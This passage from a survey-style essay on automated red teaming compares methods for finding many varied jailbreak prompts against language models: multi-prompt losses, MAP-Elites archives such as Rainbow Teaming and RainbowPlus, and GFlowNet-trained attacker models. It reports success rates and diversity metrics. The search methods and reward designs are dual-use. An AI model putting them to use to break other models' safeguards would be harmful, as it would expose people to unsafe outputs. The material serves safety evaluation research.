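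Guu and colleagues observed this loop in their parser, which learned to turn commands about a small scene into programs. For each training example, they found an average of at least 1,600 programs that produced the correct result, almost all for the wrong reason. They point out that a program 100 times as likely as another gets about 99% of the gradient, even though both earn the same reward. In one training example, a parser trained with the log-sum loss put 88.7% of its probability on a single program that was correct for the wrong reason. When tested, the parser identified people only by position, never by clothes. With equal weights and a more random search, the most likely program for the same example had a probability of only 12.2%, with the rest spread over several others.

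The concentrated parser gave that example a higher total probability of a correct result. Guu and colleagues objected to the concentration because they wanted one particular program out of the 1,600. A red teamer who needs only one failure can let the search settle on whichever harmful answer is easiest to reach. The concentration is a problem for a tester who wants to know how many kinds of harmful answer the model will give. It can also be a problem if the leading answer cannot be reached, as with the near-miss class in Gowal and colleagues' example.

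Guu and colleagues soften the concentration by raising each weight to a power β and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Setting β to 1 keeps the log-sum weights, and setting it to 0 gives every answer an equal weight, as the average of the logs does. At prompt A, the first answer's weight is 33% when β is 0, 69% when it is 0.5, 91% when it is 1 and 99.5% when it is 2. As β grows, the weights approach those of the best-member loss. Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026), in *Compote*, use a loss with the same weights to train a shopping recommender, so three of the four losses turn out to be settings of one dial:

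L_β(x) = −(1/β) log Σ pₖ^β

No setting was best in all of Guu and colleagues' tests. On five-sentence tests, moving from log-sum to equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in one domain and lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another. A more basic obstacle for red teaming is that each prompt leads to one distribution of answers, so probability given to one answer is unavailable to the others. A tester who wants several kinds of harmful answer to each be likely therefore needs several prompts.

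### Many predictions and one truth

A similar problem arises in prediction. A car ahead may go straight or turn right, and a model limited to one guess may predict a path halfway between the two, which no driver would take. In *Learning in an Uncertain World*, Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2017) let a model make several predictions, called hypotheses, and train it with a winner-takes-all loss, so each training example updates only the hypothesis closest to the true outcome.

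Suppose the outcomes 0, 1, 9 and 10 are equally likely. The best single guess under squared error is 5, with an average error of 20.5. With two guesses, or hypotheses, at 0.5 and 9.5, the average error from the nearer one is only 0.25. Each hypothesis has a cell, the set of outcomes closer to it than to any other hypothesis. Rupprecht and colleagues show that, under squared error, the best arrangement always places every hypothesis at the mean of its cell. Text has no midpoints, but Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove a comparable result for a catalogue of separate items. The best hypotheses again cover different sets of outcomes, without any added reward for diversity.

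Whether training reaches such an arrangement depends on where the hypotheses start. If they start at 4 and 100, the first is closer to all four outcomes, so it moves to 5 and the second never changes. Rupprecht and colleagues' remedy is a relaxed loss that gives the closest hypothesis a weight of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, with ε set to 0.05. The second hypothesis now moves towards the outcomes. Once it falls below 15, it is closer to 10 than the first hypothesis is, and it gets the larger weight for that outcome. However, the small weights also pull each hypothesis towards outcomes outside its cell, so in this example the two end up at 0.95 and 9.05 instead of 0.5 and 9.5.

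Winner-takes-all training also doesn't estimate how likely each cell is. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) starts from a version that trains an extra output for each hypothesis to estimate the probability that the truth lies in its cell. That version still doesn't describe how outcomes are spread within a cell, so the paper adds an estimate of that spread.

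The method also works with language models. Letzelter, Malard and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling*, attach several adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to one frozen model and let the adapters compete for each training text. In a small test on sequences from two random processes, ordinary training learned roughly the average of the two, while two competing adapters recovered both. Here, too, the same adapter could keep winning and leave the others untrained, so the researchers tried the relaxed loss and an annealed one, which starts by weighting the adapters almost equally and gradually shifts the weight to the winner. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) likewise trains several adapters on a frozen model and assigns each example to the adapter with the lowest loss.

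### Several prompts for one accepted set

The winner-takes-all loss in prediction scores many hypotheses against one true outcome, while the best-member loss in red teaming scores one prompt against many acceptable answers. Both count only the closest match, but they have opposite effects on coverage. In prediction, the true outcome changes from one example to the next, so training eventually pushes some hypothesis to cover each common outcome. In red teaming, once a single prompt has found its easiest answer, the loss doesn't push it to cover the others.

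Adding more prompts restores the original arrangement. Let a tester search for M prompts at once, x₁ to x_M, and treat the K accepted answers as the outcomes that the prompts have to cover:

L(x₁, …, x_M) = −(1/K) Σ log max p(yₖ | xⱼ)

The sum runs over the answers, and for each answer the maximum picks the prompt that makes it most likely. The answers matched to a prompt in this way form its cell. In each round the tester works out the cells, then changes each prompt to raise the average log probability of the answers in its cell. Every answer must still be likely for the average to be high, but now it only has to be likely under one of the prompts. Since a real accepted set is too large to list, K would have to stand for groups of answers, and p(yₖ | xⱼ) for the total probability of a group.

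The example of the novel's ending has three such groups: the plain sentence, the scene and the list. Suppose two searches start at prompts 1 and 5, and each may move to a neighbouring prompt that does better on its own cell. Prompt 1 makes all three groups likelier than prompt 5 does, so they all fall in the first search's cell. That search moves to prompt 2, the best compromise within reach, and stops. The second search stays at prompt 5 because its cell is empty. The final loss is 1.97.

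Under the relaxed loss, the second search has a small weight on all three versions. It moves to prompt 4, which makes each of them more likely, and becomes the better of the two searches at producing the scene and the list. The first search is left with only the plain sentence and returns to prompt 1. The loss falls to 0.98, the lowest that any two of the five prompts can achieve. A tester who took the two prompts most likely to give away the ending would choose prompts 1 and 3, but dividing the versions between the searches leads to prompts 1 and 4. Prompt 4 gives away the ending less often than prompt 3, 65% of the time instead of 75%, but it makes the list, a rarer kind of answer, six times as likely.

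No published red-teaming study appears to have tested this loss. The most similar work is *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025), which also searches for a set of prompts. In each round, its method generates variations, measures their loss on the target model and keeps those with the lowest losses. All prompts are scored on the same targets, and nothing prevents the selected prompts from being near-copies of one another.

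The construction may not work as well in red teaming as it does in prediction. In prediction, training data supply the true outcomes in realistic proportions, but a tester has to invent the list of harmful answers and decide how much each one counts. If the model will never give one of those answers, its term in the loss stays large and keeps pulling some prompt towards it. A longer list also takes more computation. With 12 openings as targets and GCG's 512 candidate substitutions for each prompt, scoring every candidate only on the openings in its own prompt's cell takes 6,144 evaluations a round, 12 times as many as for a single target. The relaxed loss needs every candidate scored on every opening, which takes 24,576 evaluations for four prompts. Because the loss divides up answers rather than prompts, two prompts could also end up with different cells by using the same trick and asking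 for different formats, and the tester would then have found one weakness twice.

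## The case for keeping the best attack of every kind

Even when a score accepts any harmful answer, a search can keep returning to the same few prompts, as the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues did. Supporters of quality-diversity search conclude that widening the accepted set isn't enough. As long as every prompt competes with every other on one number, a small variation on the current winner will usually beat a new approach that doesn't work well yet. Quality-diversity search therefore makes each prompt compete only with others of its own kind.

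### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

The idea comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program copies solutions with random changes and keeps the best copies. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain that on some problems a search must pass through worse solutions to reach the best one, so a search that accepts only improvements never reaches it. Researchers had tried to keep searches varied, for example by raising the mutation rate when progress stalled, but they still tended to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

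Novelty search, an earlier response to this problem, ignores performance. The user defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm searches for as many different behaviours as possible, stopping when one solves the task. It can beat ordinary search on misleading problems, but it works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large. That is a serious weakness for red teaming, since a prompt can be new in endless ways and most new prompts draw harmless answers.

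Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the performance score but compares only solutions of the same kind. The user chooses a few descriptors and divides each into categories or ranges, which together form a grid of cells, the archive. When the solutions are prompts, the search runs as follows:

1. Write some random prompts, score them, and place each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
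2. Selection: pick a filled cell at random and copy its prompt.
3. Mutation: change the copy.
4. Evaluation: run the new prompt on the target model and measure its score and descriptors.
5. Replacement: put the new prompt in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The occupant of a cell is its elite. If f(x) is a prompt's score and d(x) its cell, the search tries to find, for every cell z,

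E(z) = max f(x), over all prompts x with d(x) = z

The highest score in any cell is also the highest score of any prompt, so dividing the problem into cells loses nothing in principle, just as Gowal and colleagues lost nothing by attacking each wrong class separately. But MAP-Elites searches all the cells together, so a prompt from one cell can become the parent of a better prompt in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which this produced better solutions in each cell than searching each cell separately.

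### An archive with four cells

Suppose the publisher from the earlier example sorts prompts by length (short or long) and by whether they ask for the novel's ending directly or indirectly. The score is the probability that the model reveals the ending. The numbers are again invented.

| | Short, direct | Short, indirect | Long, direct | Long, indirect | Coverage | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
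| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | empty | empty | 50% | 0.40 |
| Update 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | empty | 0.20 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Update 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | empty | 0.20 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Update 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | empty | 0.20 | 75% | 0.90 |

In the first update, the search lengthens a copy of the short, indirect prompt. The new prompt scores 0.20, lower than its parent, but the search keeps it because its cell is empty. In the second update, the search rewords the short, indirect prompt and gets a score of 0.25. That is higher than the scores of the elites in two other cells but lower than the 0.30 in its own cell, so the search discards it. In the third update, the search shortens the long, indirect prompt. The result scores 0.60 and replaces the old short, indirect elite. A search that kept only its single best prompt would have discarded the long version after the first update and could not have used it as a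 parent.

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a prompt, whether or not the prompt works, so it has reached 75% even though only one prompt gives the ending away at least half the time. The QD-score, which is the sum of the elites' scores, reflects both how many cells are filled and how well their prompts work. The search never tried a long, direct request, so the empty cell is not evidence that such requests are safe.

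### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its grid crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play, and held one prompt per cell. Another language model mutated each copied prompt by rewriting it first to fit a risk category and then to fit a style.

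They also changed two steps of MAP-Elites. Their program chooses the destination cell before the mutation, favouring cells with low scores, and files the new prompt there without checking that it belongs. A judge model decides whether the new prompt replaces the old one by comparing the answers to both, instead of giving each a score. When Samvelyan and colleagues used scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, the success rate rose according to Llama Guard but was lower according to GPT-4, because the search had overfitted to the classifier that guided it.

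After 2,000 iterations of the search, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search was free to choose those prompts, and the task was harder when the harmful requests were fixed in advance. With 1,000 prompts spread over 100 requests and four answers to each prompt, Llama Guard classified attacks on 41 requests as successful, compared with 11 for a version of PAIR that used 2,000 prompts. PAIR refines an attack on one request at a time. The benchmark's own classifier found successes on only 7 requests for the search and 1 for PAIR.

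The archive itself seems to have helped. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the full method beat a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. In a separate search for trivia questions that the model would get wrong, reusing archived questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when every question started from scratch.

However, the grid alone did not keep the prompts varied. Rainbow Teaming also discards a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, and this filter removed about 24% of the rewrites. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Because the categories overlap, the search could reuse one effective prompt in many cells with small changes.

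### More prompts per cell

Rainbow Teaming can return at most one prompt per cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. In each iteration, it writes 20 candidates for a cell, filters out similar ones, and adds every remaining candidate whose estimated probability of drawing an unsafe answer exceeds 0.6. New prompts no longer replace old ones, so a candidate doesn't have to beat the prompts already in the cell.

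The RainbowPlus paper compares RainbowPlus with its own version of Rainbow Teaming, running each for 1,000 iterations on four models from each of six sets of harmful questions. To compare the methods cell by cell, it also reports a success rate for only the highest-scoring RainbowPlus prompt in each cell. On Ministral-8B with one set of questions, this rate was 95.6%, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. The largest gap was on Gemma-2-9B, where RainbowPlus reached 89.0% and Rainbow Teaming 2.8%. RainbowPlus also kept 10,418 prompts on Ministral-8B, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100.

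These figures probably overstate the improvement. The grid caps Rainbow Teaming at 100 prompts, so the hundredfold difference mostly reflects how much each method is allowed to store. The wording was about equally varied on Ministral-8B, where both methods had a diversity score of 0.84, and less varied with RainbowPlus on Gemma-2-9B (0.79 against 0.85). Rainbow Teaming as published writes one candidate at a time, so the two methods may have made different numbers of attempts in the same number of iterations. Dang and colleagues also guided their search with a small version of Llama Guard and counted successes with a larger one, which could reward the overfitting that Samvelyan and colleagues had observed.

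A second comparison used 400 fixed requests, with one iteration of ten mutations for each. Across 12 models, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% and AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds a library of attack strategies, averaged 77.2%. But on GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus scored 6.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo scored 20.5%.

### Several specialised attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use the grid to train attackers instead of only storing their prompts. They start with four copies of GPT-2 and give each one a share of 11 attack styles. With 14 risk categories, this makes 154 cells. At each step, the program names a cell and an attacker writes a prompt for it. The reward is a product of three numbers, averaged over the target model's answers:

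reward = P(right category) × P(right style) × toxicity

If the judges assign 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is their product, 0.36. A harmful answer of the wrong kind therefore gets a low reward, and an attacker cannot get a high one by writing the same prompt for every cell. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets the ones it already produces most often.

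The researchers compared their method with Rainbow Teaming and two ways of training a single attacker. The first, REINFORCE, rewards toxicity and penalizes moving too far from the starting model. The second, the GFlowNet method of Lee and colleagues, trains the attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their scores. All methods had the same number of evaluations, and the figures are averages over five runs.

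| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage, QD-score | Gemma-2-9B: coverage, QD-score | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage, QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

REINFORCE left about a third or more of the cells empty on every model, which supports the claim that a single score narrows the search. But the grid mainly added breadth, since the new method's four attackers filled more cells than the GFlowNet did, with prompts that were about as harmful on average. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen.

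The comparison also favours the new method, which trained on the grid used for scoring. Wang and colleagues partly tested for this by having a different model relabel the attack styles. The new method still led, with a QD-score of 96.2 on Llama compared with 71.7 for the GFlowNet. So the result doesn't depend on one model's style labels, but it could still depend on the list of styles, which was the same for both models.

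Rainbow Teaming's low coverage is surprising for a method that assigns every prompt to a cell. One likely reason is that it sorts prompts by the kind of attack requested, while this comparison sorted them by the kind the judges recognised. Some prompts may therefore have been in the wrong cells of its grid.

### Strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) applies MAP-Elites to descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the request and a persona, and a program turns it into a prompt. Mutation changes one of these parts, so every new attack is readable and already labeled. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges.

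Mitra ran a population of 30 for 30 generations on three commercial models and for 20 generations on Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training. The archives filled 36 of the 216 cells. The best score was 1.0 on Devstral, 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A score of 0.4 means the answer was ambiguous, and the search on Claude had no higher-scoring prompts to build on.

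These results describe how the models respond to the strategies, but they are weak evidence for the search method. Mitra did not compare it with any other method. 30 generations of 30 prompts would be enough to try each of the 36 pairs of strategy and encoding 25 times, and Mouret and Clune themselves say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a user can step through the descriptor space directly. Second strategies, personas and length make the space larger, but trying every pair is still the obvious baseline. The judge looked only for refusal phrases, and every attack used the same placeholder request, so the archive contains no information about different harms.

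### Species without a grid

All these methods need a list of kinds before the search begins. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) instead groups prompts into species by similarity and uses the species to choose parents. By default, both parents of a new prompt come from the same species, but when the best score stops improving, the program can broaden the search by taking parents from three different species.

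They tested two rules for grouping prompts into species. Under the first, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member, its leader. Under the second, it joins if it is close to a member that has enough close neighbours. The second rule can form chains, in which each prompt resembles the next but the prompts at the two ends have little in common. They tried each rule with two measures of similarity. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, and the other asks a model whether each prompt implies the other.

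Llama-3.1-8B both wrote the prompts and served as the target model. Each set-up had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. An OpenAI moderation model rated how illicit each answer was, and this score was reduced for refusals.

| Grouping rule | Similarity measure | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Embeddings | 89 | 0.69 |
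| Chain | Embeddings | 55 | 0.80 |
| Leader | Implication | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Chain | Implication | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | None | None | 0.60 |

The chain rule has the higher medians, but the 95% intervals for its advantage over the leader rule include zero with both measures (−0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.315 with implication), so ten runs were too few to rank the two rules. In every set-up, the 50 best prompts became more alike during the search, and neither rule consistently slowed this.

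The number of species was a poor guide to quality or variety. One set-up usually ended with only two species, one of which contained nearly every grouped prompt, yet it tied for the highest median score. But its best prompts were repetitive. Of the 70 ungrouped prompts that scored at least 0.9, 34 came from a single starting request. With embeddings and the chain rule, 21 species had a best prompt in that range, and they covered 20 topics. Shelar and Desell therefore recommend reporting scores, species, variety and topics together. Without a grid, the tester also has to choose a similarity measure, which determines which attacks count as the same kind.

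### A near-zero diversity score

The most damaging published result for Rainbow Teaming comes from a comparison of 37 attack methods in *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the one behind Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming. *OpenRT* reports a diversity score below 0.001 for Rainbow Teaming and describes its prompts as virtually identical. EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs, scored 0.820.

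They measured diversity on GPT-5.2 as the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of successful prompts. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only 0.5% of requests to that model. The published rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests and therefore a single success. One prompt cannot form a pair, so diversity is undefined in this case, though software might return zero.

That explanation may be wrong, because the *OpenRT* figures don't quite match the definition. HADES, an attack that uses images, has a diversity of 0.604 on GPT-5.2 but a success rate of 0.0%. Perhaps the calculation included unsuccessful prompts. If so, this version of Rainbow Teaming did produce almost the same prompt for every request, which the original method's similarity filter is meant to prevent. *OpenRT* gives no grid, number of iterations or filter setting for its version. It also classifies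 the method as multi-turn, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues sent single prompts.

The near-zero figure is therefore weak evidence of whether archives produce variety. Rainbow Teaming's success rate in the same comparison ranged from 0.5% to 96.5% across 20 models. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview it was 73.5%, which would have given Wang and colleagues well over a hundred successful prompts to compare.

### Varied requests, uniform harm

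Even an archive full of different prompts may contain only one kind of harmful answer. The descriptors in these methods mostly concern the prompt. Rainbow Teaming uses the category and style it requested from the mutating model, Mitra uses strategy, encoding and length, and Munshi and colleagues draw their 25-by-25 failure maps from two properties of the prompt. Shelar and Desell compare only the wording of prompts and acknowledge that different wording doesn't establish that the model behaves differently. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming is a partial exception, because its judge reads both the prompt and the answer to determine the risk category. But a risk category is only a topic, and answers on one topic can range from vague encouragement to detailed instructions.

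Variety among prompts shows how many ways there are to trigger a failure, but not how many different failures there are. In the four-cell archive, all four prompts could make the model give the ending away in the same plain sentence. Coverage would be 100%, but the publisher would not know whether the model would also tell the ending as a scene or a list. The result would still be useful, because it would show the publisher that a filter that blocks short, direct requests leaves the other three routes open.

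A tester who wants to know that could use the answer as the descriptor. Samvelyan and colleagues mention an earlier quality-diversity method for creative writing that archives varied outputs, though they treat it as a separate problem. In the novel example, each cell would represent one way of revealing the ending and hold the prompt most likely to produce it. Of the original five prompts, the archive would keep prompt 1 for the plain sentence, prompt 3 for the scene and prompt 4 for the list. These three prompts also minimise the loss defined earlier for sets of prompts, at 0.66 compared with 0.98 for the best pair. An archive sorted by answers would therefore combine a set-valued objective with a search for variety.

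An archive that keeps the best attack for each kind of harmful answer would take more sampling to fill than one sorted by the prompt's length or style. A tester can read those features from the prompt's text, but would have to sample many answers to estimate how often a prompt produces each kind. With only one sample, an unusual answer could put a prompt in a cell where it doesn't belong and keep out a more reliable prompt. The tester would also have to list the kinds of harmful answer in advance, and the search would not be aimed at any kind missing from that list.

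## The case for training an attacker to produce varied attacks

An archive stores prompts but does not capture what they have in common. Some researchers prefer to train a language model as the attacker, since it can write as many new prompts as the tester wants. Supporters of varied training blame the mode collapse of the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained on a reward that favoured only the highest-scoring prompts. They think an attacker should learn to draw prompts from the whole failure region, including prompts that score slightly below the best.

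### Two families of attack

Suppose an attacker can produce two families of attack, one whose prompts score 0.9 and another whose prompts score 0.8. An attacker that maximises its average score uses only the first family. One that samples in proportion to the scores uses the first 53% of the time (0.9/1.7) and the second 47%. Its average score is 0.853, about 0.05 lower, but the developer learns about both weaknesses.

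Proportional sampling is harder in practice because real attackers choose among individual prompts. A million nearly harmless prompts that score 0.001 each have a total score of 1,000, while a hundred prompts that score 0.9 each have a total of 90. An attacker that sampled strictly in proportion to score would mostly write useless prompts.

The usual remedy is to raise every score to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, the million weak prompts get almost no weight, but the split between the two families becomes 76% and 24%. When β is 0.01, the attacker uses the first family about 130,000 times as often as the second, which is almost the same as maximising the score. A family's share also depends on its size, so a family with a thousand wordings can be used far more often than an equally effective one with ten.

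### Paying for novelty

The first remedy for mode collapse still trained the attacker to maximise its reward, but added a second reward for variety. Hong and colleagues introduced this method, curiosity-driven red teaming, in 2024. It gives the attacker a bonus for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. Lee and colleagues, who used the method for comparison, describe two measures of difference, one based on wording and the other on embeddings, and a further bonus for keeping the attacker's choices random.

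The weight on novelty is hard to set. Suppose a familiar attack scores 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for novelty, while a harmless new sentence scores 0 and 0.9. If the two rewards count equally, the attack earns the higher total reward, 1.0 to 0.9. Doubling the weight on novelty reverses the order, with 1.8 for the harmless sentence and 1.1 for the attack.

Later tests showed that the novelty-seeking attacker can fail to draw harmful answers, or can succeed with little variety. In Lee and colleagues' tests against Gemma-2b-it, none of its prompts drew a harmful answer. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 37% of its prompts succeeded. They counted successful prompts with similar embeddings as one attack, which left only 4 distinct attacks, compared with 3 for the same algorithm (PPO) without the novelty bonus.

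The method was also unreliable from run to run. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) ran it three times against Gemma-3-4B, which resisted 33% of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across runs. Those figures fit two runs in which nearly every attack worked and one in which none did. All three teams were comparing it with their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully, but they agree that it is hard to make work well.

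### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace maximisation with proportional sampling. Researchers have used them to design molecules, where a chemist wants many good candidates and not just the best one. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to red teaming with this reward:

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x) is a classifier's harm score for the target model's answers to prompt x, and p₀(x) is the probability that the attacker would have written x before training. The second factor keeps prompts close to natural text, and γ controls its strength. If β and γ are both 1, sampling in proportion to R is equivalent to drawing prompts from the untrained attacker and keeping each one with a probability equal to its score. A tester could do that, but would discard nearly every prompt when failures are rare. Training is meant to produce the same mixture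 without discarding so many prompts.

The reward therefore defines the failure region relative to the text to which one model assigns high probability, which rules out the nonsense suffixes that GCG finds. The reward also favours reliable prompts, because s(x) is a geometric mean over several answers. If nine answers score 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.39, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.89.

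The attacker learns by lowering the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = [log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²

In this formula, p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x, and Z is a number that training adjusts along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt only when p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is proportional sampling. Z must then equal the sum of the rewards over all possible prompts.

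Suppose only two prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and Z is correctly set to 1.7. If the attacker writes the first prompt 99% of the time, the loss is 0.39 on the first prompt and 14.8 on the second, so training pushes hard to make the second prompt more likely again. Training to maximise reward would favour the shift towards the first prompt, because it raises the average reward from 0.853 to 0.899.

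The large loss on the second prompt has an effect only if the prompt comes up in training, which rarely happens once the attacker has nearly stopped writing it. Lee and colleagues therefore take about half the training prompts from a replay buffer of earlier attempts and have the attacker generate the rest with varying amounts of randomness.

Reusing old attempts may matter more than the choice of objective. Yun and colleagues show that when an attacker is trained to maximise reward with a penalty for moving away from its starting model, the optimum also spreads probability over many attacks, in much the same form as the GFlowNet's target. They argue that PPO struggles to reach this optimum partly because it learns from the attacker's current attempts and cannot easily reuse old ones.

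### Refitting on the successes

The GFlowNet alone did poorly on models with safety training. Only 11.57% of its prompts drew a harmful answer from Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues suggest that harmful answers were too rare to guide the training, and they found β and γ hard to balance. The p₀ factor heavily penalises long or unusual sentences. Three of their example prompts had nearly perfect harm scores, but log p₀ was −83 and −88 for two of them and −26 for the third, which made the total rewards for those two at least 10²⁴ times smaller.

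To solve this, they added a second stage, in which they collected every first-stage prompt that passed a threshold on both harm and naturalness and trained the original, untrained attacker to imitate the collection. Prompts that score 0.9 and 0.8 count equally if both pass. The second stage therefore replaces proportional sampling with something closer to even sampling from the part of the failure region that the first stage found.

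The refit raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it from 11.57% to 85.16%. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the refit took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 hours for the first stage. It also made the choice of β much less important. When the researchers tried values from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet alone lost either much of its variety or much of its success, while the refitted attacker kept both.

REINFORCE, a plain maximising method, had an even higher success rate on Gemma-2b-it, 98.45%, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. When the researchers tried the prompts on ten other models, REINFORCE's worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The refitted attacker's prompts worked between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten. A maximising attacker can have the higher success rate but reveal only one weakness to a developer.

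### Removing the normalising constant

Trajectory balance depends on Z, a sum over too many prompts to compute exactly, so it must be estimated. Suppose the attacker already samples two prompts in the right proportions, but its estimate of Z is ten times too high. The loss is still 5.3 on both prompts, and training lowers the probability of whichever one the attacker samples.

Stable-GFlowNet, which Kwon and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids the problem by comparing prompts in pairs:

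L(x₁, x₂) = [log (p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log (R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

Z appears in both halves of the comparison, so it cancels. In the example of the two families, the loss is zero when the attacker writes the first 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as often as the second. The new loss provably has the same optimum as trajectory balance, provided that every prompt has some chance of appearing and a reward above zero. The comparisons add little computation, because the attacker still processes each prompt in a batch only once.

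They also made two changes to the reward signal. First, training skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, since chance variation in the target model's answers could explain the difference. Second, a filter removes the reward for gibberish, which toxicity classifiers often score at 0.2 to 0.3. The filter averages the log-probabilities of only a prompt's least likely tokens and sets the reward to zero if the average falls below a threshold. Prompts above the threshold receive no penalty, so the attacker can move further from its starting model than the p₀ factor would allow.

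The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts for each combination of loss and fluency rule.

| Fluency rule | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the reward by the starting model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Require a minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Require a minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

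Skipping near-ties raised the last figure to 121. In the main experiment, the full method found 134 distinct attacks and the older GFlowNet about 18, with success rates of 93% and 94%. Much of the gain came from the fluency filter, although the method is named after its new loss. The filter raised the count from 14 to 67 with trajectory balance unchanged, while the new loss added only six attacks under the old fluency rule.

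The advantage also shrank on models the attacker had not trained against. On gpt-oss-20B, Stable-GFlowNet's prompts included 90 distinct successful attacks, compared with 78 from a model that had seen a few example attacks and written more like them.

### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues noticed that a GFlowNet attacker can vary its wording while staying on one subject. Its prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B were fairly diverse by embedding distance, but the ones they print are all about finding out where people live. They therefore also measure how often two of an attacker's prompts fall into different hazard categories.

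Their method, Active Attacks, trains the target model at regular intervals during the search to refuse the successful prompts collected so far. If this lowers the first family's score from 0.9 to 0.05, a proportional sampler will use that family only about 6% of the time, and even a maximising attacker will switch to the second. To stop the attacker from returning to old attacks, they also reset it to its untrained state and empty the replay buffer. After five rounds, they train a final attacker on the successes from every round. The retraining adds 78 minutes to a search of about 22.5 hours.

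Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of 11 hazard categories, while REINFORCE, the novelty reward and the older GFlowNet each converged on one. These counts rest mostly on short lists of example prompts, and a category label doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. For example, one of the six examples is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the classifier labels as specialised advice.

Because the target model changes, a late attack might work only on a retrained version that nobody plans to release. But the final attacker's prompts still succeeded 89% of the time on average against the four original target models, compared with 97% for the older GFlowNet's prompts. Covering the extra categories therefore lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The new prompts also got past a model hardened against the GFlowNet's attacks far more often than the GFlowNet's prompts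 got past a model hardened against the new ones.

### Attackers that narrow anyway

Retraining the target model doesn't always keep an attacker varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three runs in which an attacker and a target model trained against each other for 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker was updated twice and the target model once. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no reward for variety.

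Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request. By the end of training, it had fallen to 61–63% of its value for the untrained attacker. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original target model had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. Attacks that presented a request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

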